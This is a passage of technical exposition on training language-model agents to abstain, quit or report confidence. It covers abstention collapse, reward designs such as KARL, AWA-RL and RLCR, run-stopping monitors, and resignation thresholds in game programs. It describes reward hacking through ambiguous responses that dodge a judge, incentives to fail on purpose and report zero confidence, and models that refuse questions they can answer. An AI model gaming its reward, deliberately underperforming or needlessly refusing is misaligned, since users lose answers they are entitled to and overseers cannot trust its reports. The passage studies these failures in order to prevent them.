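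With a penalty of λ = 4.5, the agent is meant to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. On a question that it gets right 70% of the time, training discourages answering when several attempts in a group answer, but encourages it when only one does. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, calculate that the agent settles at roughly one answer per group on such questions. How often it answers then depends on the group size instead of the penalty.

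With a small penalty or credit, the threshold rises instead. Zhang and colleagues' credit of 0.05 implies a threshold of 5%, but in groups with a single answer the threshold rises to 50%. An agent that is right 30% of the time would then learn to quit even more, which may help explain why their agent quit on almost everything.

### Why the pull back to the original model fails

Many training programs also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. A designer might expect the penalty to stop a collapse, since a model that quits on everything behaves very differently from one that rarely quits.

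Che and colleagues show why it may not. Let a be the probability of answering, and let v be the number inside the model that controls it:

a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

If answering earns m on average and quitting earns 0, the expected reward is a × m. The direction and strength of the update to v is then

a × (1 − a) × [m − β × (v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the original value of v and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The first term in the square brackets comes from the reward and the second from the pull back to the original model. Both have the same multiplier, a × (1 − a). It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As answering becomes rare, the reward stops pushing, but the original model stops pulling too.

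The KL penalty for quitting on everything is also limited. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, it would be about 2.1 × β, or only 0.002 at the weight Gao and colleagues used (β = 0.001).

A language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so losses on hard ones can also make it stop answering easy ones. If it learned about each question separately, this wouldn't matter, because answering would become rare only on questions where m is negative, which it should decline.

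### Why the average reward rises

Suppose λ is 4.5, and the model has a 25% chance of being right on the hard 80% of questions and a 95% chance on the easy 20%. Answering a hard question earns −3.13 on average, and answering an easy one earns +0.73.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −2.36 |
| Quits on everything | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | +0.15 |

If training can change only the model's overall tendency to answer, the average reward rises from −2.36 towards 0 as the model stops answering. That is 94% of the possible improvement, so the reward curve looks good even though the model now abstains on questions it would nearly always get right. The rise also slows, because a model that rarely answers has little to learn from. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training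 time. A designer can detect the problem by tracking the abstention rate on questions the model could answer before training.

### A collapse on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions and λ = 4.5. To make answering everything lose points, they drew 80% of the training questions from those the model got right only 15–35% of the time, and the other 20% from those it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be either a symbol for answering or a symbol for refusing, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer.

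They then measured that probability on 500 other questions that the model usually got right. The median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Yet the model was still right 94–97% of the time when they forced it to answer these questions, so it had lost the tendency to use knowledge it still had.

Each run had a control that removed the reward's effect on the hard questions but kept the pull towards the original model. In these controls, the median probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that losses on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward's push measured zero on the collapsed models but was still strong in the controls. The pull towards the original model was almost zero on the collapsed models.

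These runs compared each attempt with the average of the others in its group and didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the distortions that division causes can't explain the collapse. Removing the division isn't enough to prevent a collapse. Che and colleagues tested the effects of the division only on a small four-parameter component that used a signal from a frozen model. The results closely matched their predictions, but they haven't confirmed those predictions by training a full language model.

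They also trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B once. It was already cautious. When it had the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, and recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. In the control, the probability rose to 0.93 within ten steps.

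The recovery suggests a collapse needn't be permanent, but waiting for a recovery would often be impractical. Gao and colleagues trained for at most 300 steps, and a run of that length would have ended long before this recovery began.

### When a collapse is likely

The mathematical account has three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on a shared signal with a limited range, so that a general shift towards quitting can outweigh the model's confidence on easy questions.
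- Quitting is an action the model takes during training.

In the simplified models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. For example, a simulated model with a separate parameter for each question learned to answer the right questions.

A harsher penalty makes the first condition easier to meet, because it raises the success rate needed to break even when answering everything. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 leaderboard of factual knowledge that used λ = 1. Only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at launch. They infer that the others would start drifting towards refusal if developers trained them on such questions with that reward. This inference assumes that the models refuse only when their confidence is below a sharp threshold. Developers could also choose easier training questions to avoid this drift.

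Several standard techniques don't help much. A bonus for varied behaviour has the same vanishing multiplier as the KL penalty. *DAPO* includes a technique that discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones. This makes each update larger by using more attempts, but Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the average push from the reward unchanged for a given number of attempts.

Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would keep the model answering some questions, but with the usual weights it would still answer very rarely. In the example above, with β = 0.001 and a single tendency to answer, it would answer fewer than one question in 2,000.

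### Mix in questions where quitting earns nothing

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, changes both the reward and the order of training. Its adaptive reward depends on whether any attempt in the group is correct:

| | Correct answer | Quit | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No attempt is correct | – | +1 | −1 |

This removes the credit for quitting on questions the model has just shown it can answer. But it doesn't remove the early push towards quitting, because two quits in a group with six wrong answers still get +1.73 each. Quitting can also reinforce itself. An attempt that quits can't show that the question is solvable, so the more the model quits, the more often quitting earns credit. For example, if the model is right 20% of the time, eight answers include a correct one 83% of the time, but two answers include one only 36% of the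 time.

KARL therefore begins with a mixed stage that uses the adaptive reward on half the questions and the binary reward on the other half. Under the binary reward, a group with no success has no effect on training. A second stage uses the adaptive reward on all questions to turn remaining errors into abstentions. The table shows results on NaturalQuestions.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
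|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | three-valued reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | three-valued reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

With KARL, Llama gives 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per hundred questions than with the three-valued reward. About 60% of the extra answers are right, above the 50% threshold for λ = 1, so the three-valued reward had made Llama too cautious even by that reward's own standard.

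At λ = 1, Qwen scores +6.8 per hundred questions with the three-valued reward, even though it abstains on 83% of them. With KARL it scores only +2.1, because just 43% of the extra answers are right. To diagnose a collapse, the designer therefore has to know both the abstention rate and how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined.

Gao and colleagues favour KARL on both models, based on a combined score that doesn't correspond to a fixed penalty for errors. An operator whose error penalty λ is above 1.5 would prefer even Llama's more cautious version.

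Further tests with Llama show that the mixed stage matters more than the adaptive reward:

| First stage | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive reward only | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% binary | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| 50% binary | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% binary | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% |

The adaptive reward alone does little better than the three-valued one. If the first stage uses only the binary reward, the model stops abstaining and never starts again, so the designer has to preserve both answering and abstaining.

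KARL's results also depend on group size and the choice of training questions. With groups of four instead of eight, accuracy fell to 32.2% and abstention rose to 56.8%, probably because four attempts are more likely than eight to all fail on a question the model can solve. When Llama was trained on questions so easy that it got about 90% of them right, it abstained on only 0.5% of test questions.

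The three-valued reward also lowered accuracy more than KARL did outside factual questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% with the three-valued reward and to 62.5% with KARL.

### Tie the credit to measured success

A less drastic approach is to give more credit for quitting on hard questions and less on easy ones. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from the three-valued reward with λ = 1. If a share q of the submitted answers in a group is right, they set the ideal quit credit at

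1 − 2q

This is +1 if every answer is wrong, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are right.

Simply putting this credit into the reward makes training reinforce rare successes less strongly. Suppose a group has one correct answer, three wrong ones and four quits, so q = 0.25 and the credit is 0.5. The higher credit raises the group's mean and standard deviation, which reduces the correct answer's advantage from +1.89 to +1.26. When Pan and colleagues tried this approach, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%, and the quality of abstention barely improved.

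TIAR instead calculates the advantages with the original reward, then adds 1 − 2q to the advantage of each quit. In the example, the advantage of each quit rises from +0.38 to +0.88, while that of the correct answer stays at +1.89.

However, this makes the early problem worse. In a group with two quits and six wrong answers, q is zero, so the quits' advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.73. The method discourages quitting only once the model gets more than half of its submitted answers right.

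The measured benefit is also too small to show whether TIAR works. On AbstentionBench, TIAR beat the three-valued reward in abstention quality on 17 of 31 datasets, but in accuracy on only 11 of 24. TIAR is reported to have the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but that count includes ties and combines the best results from two different models. Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps. A version with 30% of the adjustment did worse than versions with none or all of it, which may be due to chance differences between runs.

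### Set a separate credit for each question

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, AWA-RL, estimates the agent's success rate on each question before training it to quit. If that rate is p, the starting credit is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage factor" between 0 and 1. They raise any rate below 5% to 5% so that hard questions don't get too much credit. With γ = 0.2, quitting earns 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate and 0.13 on one with a 50% rate. Before any further adjustment, quitting is then worth more than answering only when the chance of success is below about 25%.

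The method also lowers the credit during training if the agent quits more often than the estimated success rates imply, down to −1 if it quits on everything. For example, if the expected quit rate is 20% but the agent quits 60% of the time, a credit of 0.13 falls to −0.44. Quits then score below wrong answers, which earn 0, and a quit's advantage in a group with six wrong answers changes from +1.73 to −1.73. The size of a fixed credit has no effect in such groups, but this correction can work because it changes the credit's sign.

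The table shows average results on three sets of questions. Some agents first imitated 5,000 examples of successful searching by a stronger model.

| First imitated examples? | Reward for quitting | Correct | Quit | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| No | fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| No | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Yes | none | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
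| Yes | fixed at 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Yes | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

Without the examples, AWA-RL avoids the collapse and prevents almost 20 wrong answers per hundred questions, but it also loses 3.4 correct ones. When the agent imitates the examples first, even a fixed credit of 0.20 doesn't cause a collapse. AWA-RL still does better, with 4.1 more correct answers per hundred and about the same number of wrong ones. Much of the protection may therefore come from teaching the agent to search before rewarding it for quitting.

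Setting γ too high can hurt the agent's results. With γ = 1 and no examples, the agent got only 32.2% right and 31.8% wrong, which is fewer right and more wrong than with γ = 0.2. Too much credit for quitting probably kept it from learning to search.

The correction for excess quitting responds to the overall quit rate, so when it makes the credit for quitting negative, guessing earns more than quitting even on questions the agent has no chance of answering. The correction also can't help an agent that always quits, because eight quits on the same question still earn identical rewards.

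### Check for answers that hide a quit

An agent can also exploit the credit for quitting if a language model judges whether a response is correct, wrong or a quit. Gao and colleagues found that this encouraged ambiguous responses, which the judge might accept as correct if they contained the answer and count as quits otherwise.

If this always works, a response that contains the answer with probability p earns p on average, because the agent never incurs the penalty for errors. That is more than the agent would earn from either an honest quit or a plain answer.

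Gao and colleagues closed this loophole by searching each response for phrases such as "I don't know", counting any match as a quit, and sending only the remaining responses to the judge. An agent could still find phrases that the search misses, so a separate quit action that ends the episode is safer where the set-up allows one.

### Why other runs did not collapse

One objection is that Wei and colleagues trained with a three-valued reward and Pan and colleagues used a modified version of it, yet neither group reported a collapse. Both models that Wei and colleagues trained still answered more than half of the test questions.

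Che and colleagues reply that both projects used λ = 1. The intended threshold was already 50%, so groups with a single answer couldn't move it. But a collapse is still possible, since Gao and colleagues' Llama reached 100% abstention with the same λ.

They also suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on those training questions, especially when the model could consult retrieved documents. This is plausible but uncertain. Before training, about 41% of the answers Wei and colleagues' Llama submitted with retrieved documents were right, averaged over their four test sets, which is below the 50% needed to break even. After training with the two-valued reward, 52% were right, so answering everything may have lost points at first and stopped doing so as the model improved.

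The abstention rates already show that Wei and colleagues' models hadn't collapsed, though Che and colleagues are right that a rising average reward doesn't rule out a collapse.

So the three-valued reward can cause a collapse but doesn't always do so. It's unclear how often it would in ordinary training, because the clearest demonstration used a mixture of questions built to meet the conditions for collapse. That study also restricted the decision to the first token and didn't test refusals written in the model's own words. All of these experiments used questions with short answers, although Zhang and colleagues' agents could search several times first. We don't know whether agents that can quit at any point in a long task are more or less vulnerable.

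## Reward an honest success estimate and set the threshold later

Abstention collapse can only happen if the agent can quit during training, so one remedy is to remove that option. The agent attempts every task and then gives a confidence report, which states the probability that its attempt succeeded. Training scores both the result and the report. The operator later sets the threshold, the lowest reported probability at which to accept a result.

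### Why the true probability is the best report

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if no report scores better on average than the true probability. The Brier score, which Braun used to compare labels for unfinished chess games, is proper. If c is the reported chance and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent loses (c − y)². When the true chance is p, the average loss is

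p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when c equals p. If the true chance is 0.3, reporting 0.3 loses 0.21 on average, reporting 0.5 loses 0.25, and reporting 0.9 loses 0.57.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the agent's penalty were the absolute difference between c and y, it would do best to report zero when its true chance of success was 0.3.

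### Why the Brier score alone rewards failure

The second term, p × (1 − p), depends on how good the agent is. It is largest at an even chance and zero when the agent is certain to succeed or fail. An honest agent with a 0.3 chance of success loses 0.21, but if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports zero, it loses nothing. If its chance falls only to 0.2 and it reports that, its loss still shrinks to 0.16. Che and colleagues show that the Brier score alone pushes accuracy down on every question where the agent has less than an even chance.

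Adding a reward for being correct fixes this. If correctness has weight w and the agent's true chance of being correct is p, an honest agent earns w × p − p × (1 − p) on average. The table uses p = 0.3.

| Weight on correctness | Honest attempt | Deliberate failure, reported as 0 | Effect of raising the chance to 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.21 | 0 | −0.004 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.001 |
| 1 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.006 |
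| 2 | +0.39 | 0 | +0.016 |

At a weight of 0.5, small improvements raise the reward, but deliberate failure still earns more than an honest attempt. At a weight of 1, the honest attempt earns more, but the agent has almost no incentive to improve on tasks it nearly always fails. The average reward is then p², so raising the chance of success from 0 to 1% adds 0.0001. At a weight of 2, the same improvement adds about 0.01. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a weight above 1.

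### What happened when researchers trained both together

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced this combined reward, with a weight of 1, for language models that learn to reason. They call the method RLCR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for an answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Calibration error on other tasks |
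|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence. Ranking is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so random confidence would score 0.5. After binary training, the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

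Ranking matters at least as much as calibration for setting a threshold. A model that reported 62% on every question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its average Brier loss would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR, so RLCR learned to distinguish questions only moderately well. On other kinds of questions, RLCR's stated confidence was off by about 21 points.

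On mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A second model trained only to grade the first one's answers was just as well calibrated and ranked them better (0.78 compared with 0.67). But using it means running two large models, and it ranked answers less well than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models fall into the trap in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards, including the logarithmic score, a proper rule whose penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources.

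| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| correctness and Brier score, equal weights | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| correctness and double-weight Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier score is equivalent to giving correctness a weight of 0.5. As the calculation predicts, this did the most damage on hard questions, where the model lost more than half of its correct answers. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, which in effect let them quit even though the designers hadn't offered that option.

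The incentive doesn't always determine the outcome. On one set of mathematics problems, the double-weight reward barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. On another set, it drove accuracy to almost zero. A different reward, which Tan and colleagues prove gives no incentive to fail and which leans towards underconfidence, still cut accuracy on the easy problems in that second set from 53% to 33%.

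### Why the report is harder to collapse

When quitting is an action, the gradient from the reward and the pull back toward the original model both weaken as the agent answers less often. When the agent instead reports its chance of success, c, and is rewarded with the Brier score, the gradient on the report is 2 × (p − c), where p is the true chance. That gradient shrinks only as the report approaches the truth. The agent also keeps answering, so training continues to show whether it was right.

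Che and colleagues tested this on the mixture of hard and easy questions that had made their models stop answering. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times with a correctness weight of 2. Coverage, the share of answerable questions on which the model's success estimate cleared the threshold, rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage ended at 98%, accuracy at 94% and the Brier loss at 0.05.

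This is good evidence that the agent keeps answering, but weaker evidence that its reports are informative. If the accuracy and Brier figures describe the same questions, reporting 69% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.21, slightly better than the trained agent's.

Che and colleagues measured the model's confidence with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations after it had read the question, rather than having the model state its confidence in words. A model that states its confidence has to choose which number to write, and if it almost never writes high numbers, training has few chances to reinforce them. Che and colleagues argue that this rarely matters because language models start out overconfident.

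The reports can also be only as accurate as the completion check. If the check passes 30% of unfinished work, an agent that knows its work is unfinished scores best by reporting a success probability of 0.3.

### Serving many error penalties with one model

With a confidence report, operators with different error penalties can use the same model and each apply their own threshold.

The RLCR reward is an average of three-valued rewards. In the equivalent setup, the agent would report c, and then a threshold t would be drawn at random, with low thresholds more likely (the density is 2 × (1 − t)). If c is above t, the agent submits and earns 1 for a correct result or −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Otherwise it quits and earns 0. Its average reward over all thresholds is 1 − (1 − c)² if it is right and −c² if it is wrong, which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward of their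 safe type is such an average with some choice of weights, plus a fixed bonus, possibly zero, for being correct.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) aims for the same flexibility without asking the model to report a success estimate. The user states a target in the prompt, such as 90%, and the model answers only if it expects to be right at least that often. In an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, the model's error rate hardly changed with the target. Its developers blamed noise from training on targets across the full range, while Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model has too little capacity to handle every penalty for wrong answers.

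He and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation, which hides the size of the penalty in any group with only one or two different rewards, as most groups had. They stop dividing, but a target of 90% implies a penalty of 9, and groups with penalties that large would then dominate training. They therefore shrink all three rewards at high targets, more strongly as training goes on. By the end, the rewards at a 90% target are 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

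Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy among its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Per hundred questions, the model produced roughly 14 fewer correct answers and 16 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.9.

The method brings back the quit action, which reintroduces some risk of collapse. Training drew most targets evenly from 0 to 90%, so answering was the better choice in many episodes, and this may have protected the model from collapse. The model's calibration was comparable to RLCR's at this size. The method needs no outside program to compare a report with a threshold, which He and colleagues count as an advantage, although that comparison takes one line of code.

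### Deciding when enough is known

Like the credit for quitting, a success estimate reported at the end of an attempt doesn't save any steps by itself. To save steps, the agent has to estimate its chance of success while it is still working.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to recognise when it has enough information. In their medical task, one model questioned a simulated patient, a second decided after each reply whether to stop, and a third then made the diagnosis. To create training examples from 1,233 diagnosis problems, they measured how often the diagnosis would be right at each point in a conversation. They labelled a point "terminate" where a single question and answer raised that rate by at least 50 percentage points. Then they swapped that last exchange for one that left the success rate below 30% and labelled the new version "continue". GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision,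 and the stopping model learned to imitate both the reasons and the decisions.

The two versions are about the same length and differ only in whether they include the decisive fact. These pairs work like impossible tasks matched with solvable twins. A model trained on unpaired examples became more willing to stop as conversations grew longer, whatever the patient had said, while the model trained on pairs became much more willing to stop when the useful answer arrived.

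CaRT made more correct diagnoses than a rule that stops after a fixed number of questions, while asking the same number on average. The untrained model and the one trained on unpaired examples did about as well as that rule on familiar cases but worse on dermatology cases. CaRT still beat the rule on dermatology cases, but by a smaller margin. It also solved more problems with fewer tokens on the 2025 AIME.

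The pairs contributed more than the written reasons. In a direct test on 102 conversations, the model trained on pairs without reasons made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 66% for full CaRT and 57% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suspect the model trained without reasons had overfitted to familiar cases. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions but didn't penalize questions, made the conversations longer.

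CaRT teaches a model when to submit, but not when to give up. Its medical examples come from conversations in which a decisive fact eventually appeared, so a model trained only on them is unlikely to learn to give up when no such fact exists.

### Stopping runs that will probably fail

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to watch a coding agent and end runs that are likely to fail. The training signal is whether each finished run passed its tests. Every excerpt from a failed run is labeled "abort", and excerpts from successful runs are labeled "continue" or, near the end, "deliver". Unlike BAGEN, which estimates whether the agent will finish within its budget, *StopLoss* counts a slow run that eventually passes as a success.

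The monitor was trained on 61,315 excerpts. At step 5 and every three steps after that, it receives the step count and the agent's last three actions with their results. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set. They then replayed complete runs to see which ones the monitor would have stopped.

| Benchmark and agent | Successes lost | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
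|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

If stopping avoids a fraction g of the original spending, monitoring adds a fraction m, and the monitor loses a fraction r of successes, the cost per solved task changes by a factor of

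(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This is below 1 when g is greater than m + r. A cheap monitor can therefore be more useful than an accurate one. Claude Opus 5 ranked Sonnet's runs on Verified better than StopLoss did (0.75 compared with 0.56), but raised the cost per solved task by 35% because its checks were expensive. The GPT-5.6 Sol judge's checks on Verified cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent running the coding agent on all the tasks.

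But this measure values each lost success at only the average cost of a solved task, which was about 9 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified. The monitor lost 3 of 306 successes there and saved about $1.55, or roughly 50 cents per lost success. Someone who needs the bug fixed would usually pay more than that. On Pro, the monitor cut GPT-5.6 Luna's total spending by about 45%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104.

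A threshold on the chance of success also doesn't account for how long success would take. In the earlier example with recognisable tasks, the agent should give up on a quick task when the chance that it is solvable drops below about 7%, and on a slow task when that chance drops below 40%. With a single threshold for both, the agent would abandon quick tasks too early or slow ones too late, so it also needs to estimate the remaining work.

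### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

All of this assumes that a model's stated confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. Models answered a question and stated their confidence, then chose whether to give a user that answer or say "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness. After calibration, the probabilities the models assigned to their answer options mostly showed no such gap, and they predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

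This could happen even with honest reports, if the model withheld every answer below some confidence level. So Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

The finding is a strong argument against thresholding the confidence of a model that hasn't been trained to report it. It is a weaker argument against RLCR, which scores the model's stated confidence against the actual result. After RLCR training, stated confidence ranked HotpotQA answers about as well (0.69) as the answer probabilities of the model trained on the binary reward (0.72). Nobody seems to have repeated Kumaran's test on a model trained with RLCR.

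### When an attempt can't be undone

An operator can discard a doubtful answer to a question, but can't undo a payment the agent has already made. If an agent cancels a customer's flight before looking for a replacement, then reports a 40% chance that it did the job properly, the report is useful but the customer has already lost the seat. Forcing an agent to attempt a task is therefore suitable in simulated training environments and for work it can do on a copy, such as a draft or a separate branch of code.

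In real use, the agent would have to estimate its chance of success before the first irreversible step. An agent that is well calibrated on finished attempts may be poorly calibrated at that point, because the estimate covers work it hasn't done yet. During training, the designer would therefore have to collect and score estimates at the same point in each attempt.

### When estimates start to control stopping

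Liang and colleagues' results show that a threshold can transfer badly between benchmarks. The same setting lost 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successes on Verified but 27.8% on Pro, although the monitor ranked runs almost equally well on both. Most of the increase probably came from higher failure scores on successful runs. Liang and colleagues point out that successful runs were also longer on Pro, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake, but the median rose only from 13 steps to 16, which adds one check to the usual three.

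Including the threshold in training can distort the estimates further. Che and colleagues tried making the Brier score constant for all reports below the threshold. This removed the incentive to report accurately in that range, and the learned confidence settled at the threshold. Ending the episode for a fixed reward whenever the report falls too low would have much the same effect and would turn the report back into a quit action.

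A monitor's success estimates can become inaccurate even if the monitor never influences the agent's training. Once it stops a run, nobody learns whether that run would have succeeded. If its developers later retrain it on completed runs, the data will leave out the runs with the lowest estimates, so retraining won't correct its false alarms.

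## Let some abandoned episodes run on to count the wrong quits

When an agent quits or a monitor stops it, we can't tell from the data what would have happened if it had continued. The record is the same whether the task was impossible or the agent was one step from solving it. Rerunning the task from the start only partly resolves this, because the new attempt may take a different route. Mohamadi and colleagues' model solved most of its abandoned puzzles on another try, but the original attempts might still have failed had they continued.

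A continuation holdout estimates how often an agent quits wrongly. The designer disables quitting in a random share of episodes, records when the agent would have quit, and lets each episode run to its end. The estimate is the share of episodes with a recorded quit that succeed anyway. The method comes from programs that learn board games by playing against themselves, where quitting means resigning.

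### Why game programs resign

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learns from games against itself much as Braun's chess program does. It searches before each move and labels every position with the final result of the game. Its network rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so a value of −0.90 corresponds to a 5% chance of winning.

Resigning lost games saves a lot of search time. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that their program played 4.9 million games in its first run, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. If resigning cut 50 moves from each game, it would save about three years of search.

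If a player resigns a game it would have won, the program stores a loss and applies that wrong label to every position in the game.

### How wrong resignations lead to more of them

Suppose a program resigns whenever it rates its chance of winning below 10%. In position A, it correctly rates its chance at 8%, so it resigns. Every stored game that reaches A is then recorded as a loss, and the program learns to rate its chance there at 0%.

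From position B, play reaches A half the time and otherwise reaches a position with a 16% chance of winning. The true chance at B is 12%, so the program used to play on. With A rated at 0%, it rates B at 8% and resigns there too. Position C leads to B half the time and otherwise to a position with an 18% chance. The true chance at C is 15%, but once B is also rated at 0%, C's rating falls to 9%. The program now resigns positions that it would win 15% of the time, even though the threshold hasn't changed, and its records seem to support those resignations.

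Playing out a tenth of the games doesn't break this loop by itself. If those games join the others in training, the average result stored for A is a 0.8% chance of winning, and B's rating still falls to 8.4%, which is below the threshold. The played-out games help because they show that 8% of the resignations at A were wrong, so the developer can make the threshold stricter. The developer could also discard the labels from resigned games and give each comparable played-out game ten times the weight. That would restore the correct average, but the ratings would depend on far fewer games.

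Tian's *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* describes such a loop in Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi. The network overestimated White's chances in Go, so Black resigned too early and lost many games, which left the stored games unbalanced. The program adjusted its resignation threshold automatically, but the adjustment lagged. Tian considered a large store of past games key, probably because a burst of bad results then makes up a smaller share of the training data.

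Wrong resignations distort the network's estimate of the opening most when only one side makes them. If Black wrongly resigns 5% of all games and White never does, an even game appears to give Black only a 45% chance of winning. If both players made these errors equally often, the errors would cancel out at the start of the game, but not in the positions where the players resign.

### How to set the threshold

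The procedure has four steps:

1. Before a game starts, decide at random whether to disable resignation in it.
2. In those games, note when the program would have resigned under each possible threshold.
3. Play to the end and count the games that the would-be resigner didn't lose.
4. Use the loosest threshold that keeps the share of such errors below a target.

The developer has to choose at random, before each game starts, whether it will be played to the end. If the developer played out only the games that looked interesting or close, the error rate would describe those games and not the ones that the program normally resigns.

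One game can test many resignation thresholds. If a player's value drops as low as −0.80 and the player then recovers to draw, the game counts as a wrong resignation for thresholds of −0.70 and −0.80, but not for −0.90, because the program would have played on.

| Program | Source | Games played out | When it resigns the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Silver and colleagues | 10% | below a threshold chosen to keep wrong resignations under 5% |
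| Othello program | *OLIVAW* (2021) | 10% at first, then more | below a threshold chosen in the same way |
| AlphaZero, retrained on chess | McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* | 20% | at an expected score of 5% or less |
| Chess program from 2026 | Braun | 20% | below a threshold chosen to keep a cautious estimate of the error rate under 2.5% |

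The 5% in the AlphaZero row is an expected score estimated by the network, while the 5% in the rows above it is the share of wrong resignations, measured in games that the program finished. The two can differ even if the estimate is accurate, because a draw counts as half a win. A chess player with an expected score of 5% might win none of its games and draw 10% of them. Braun counts resigning a game that would have been drawn as an error, so by that measure 10% of these resignations would be wrong.

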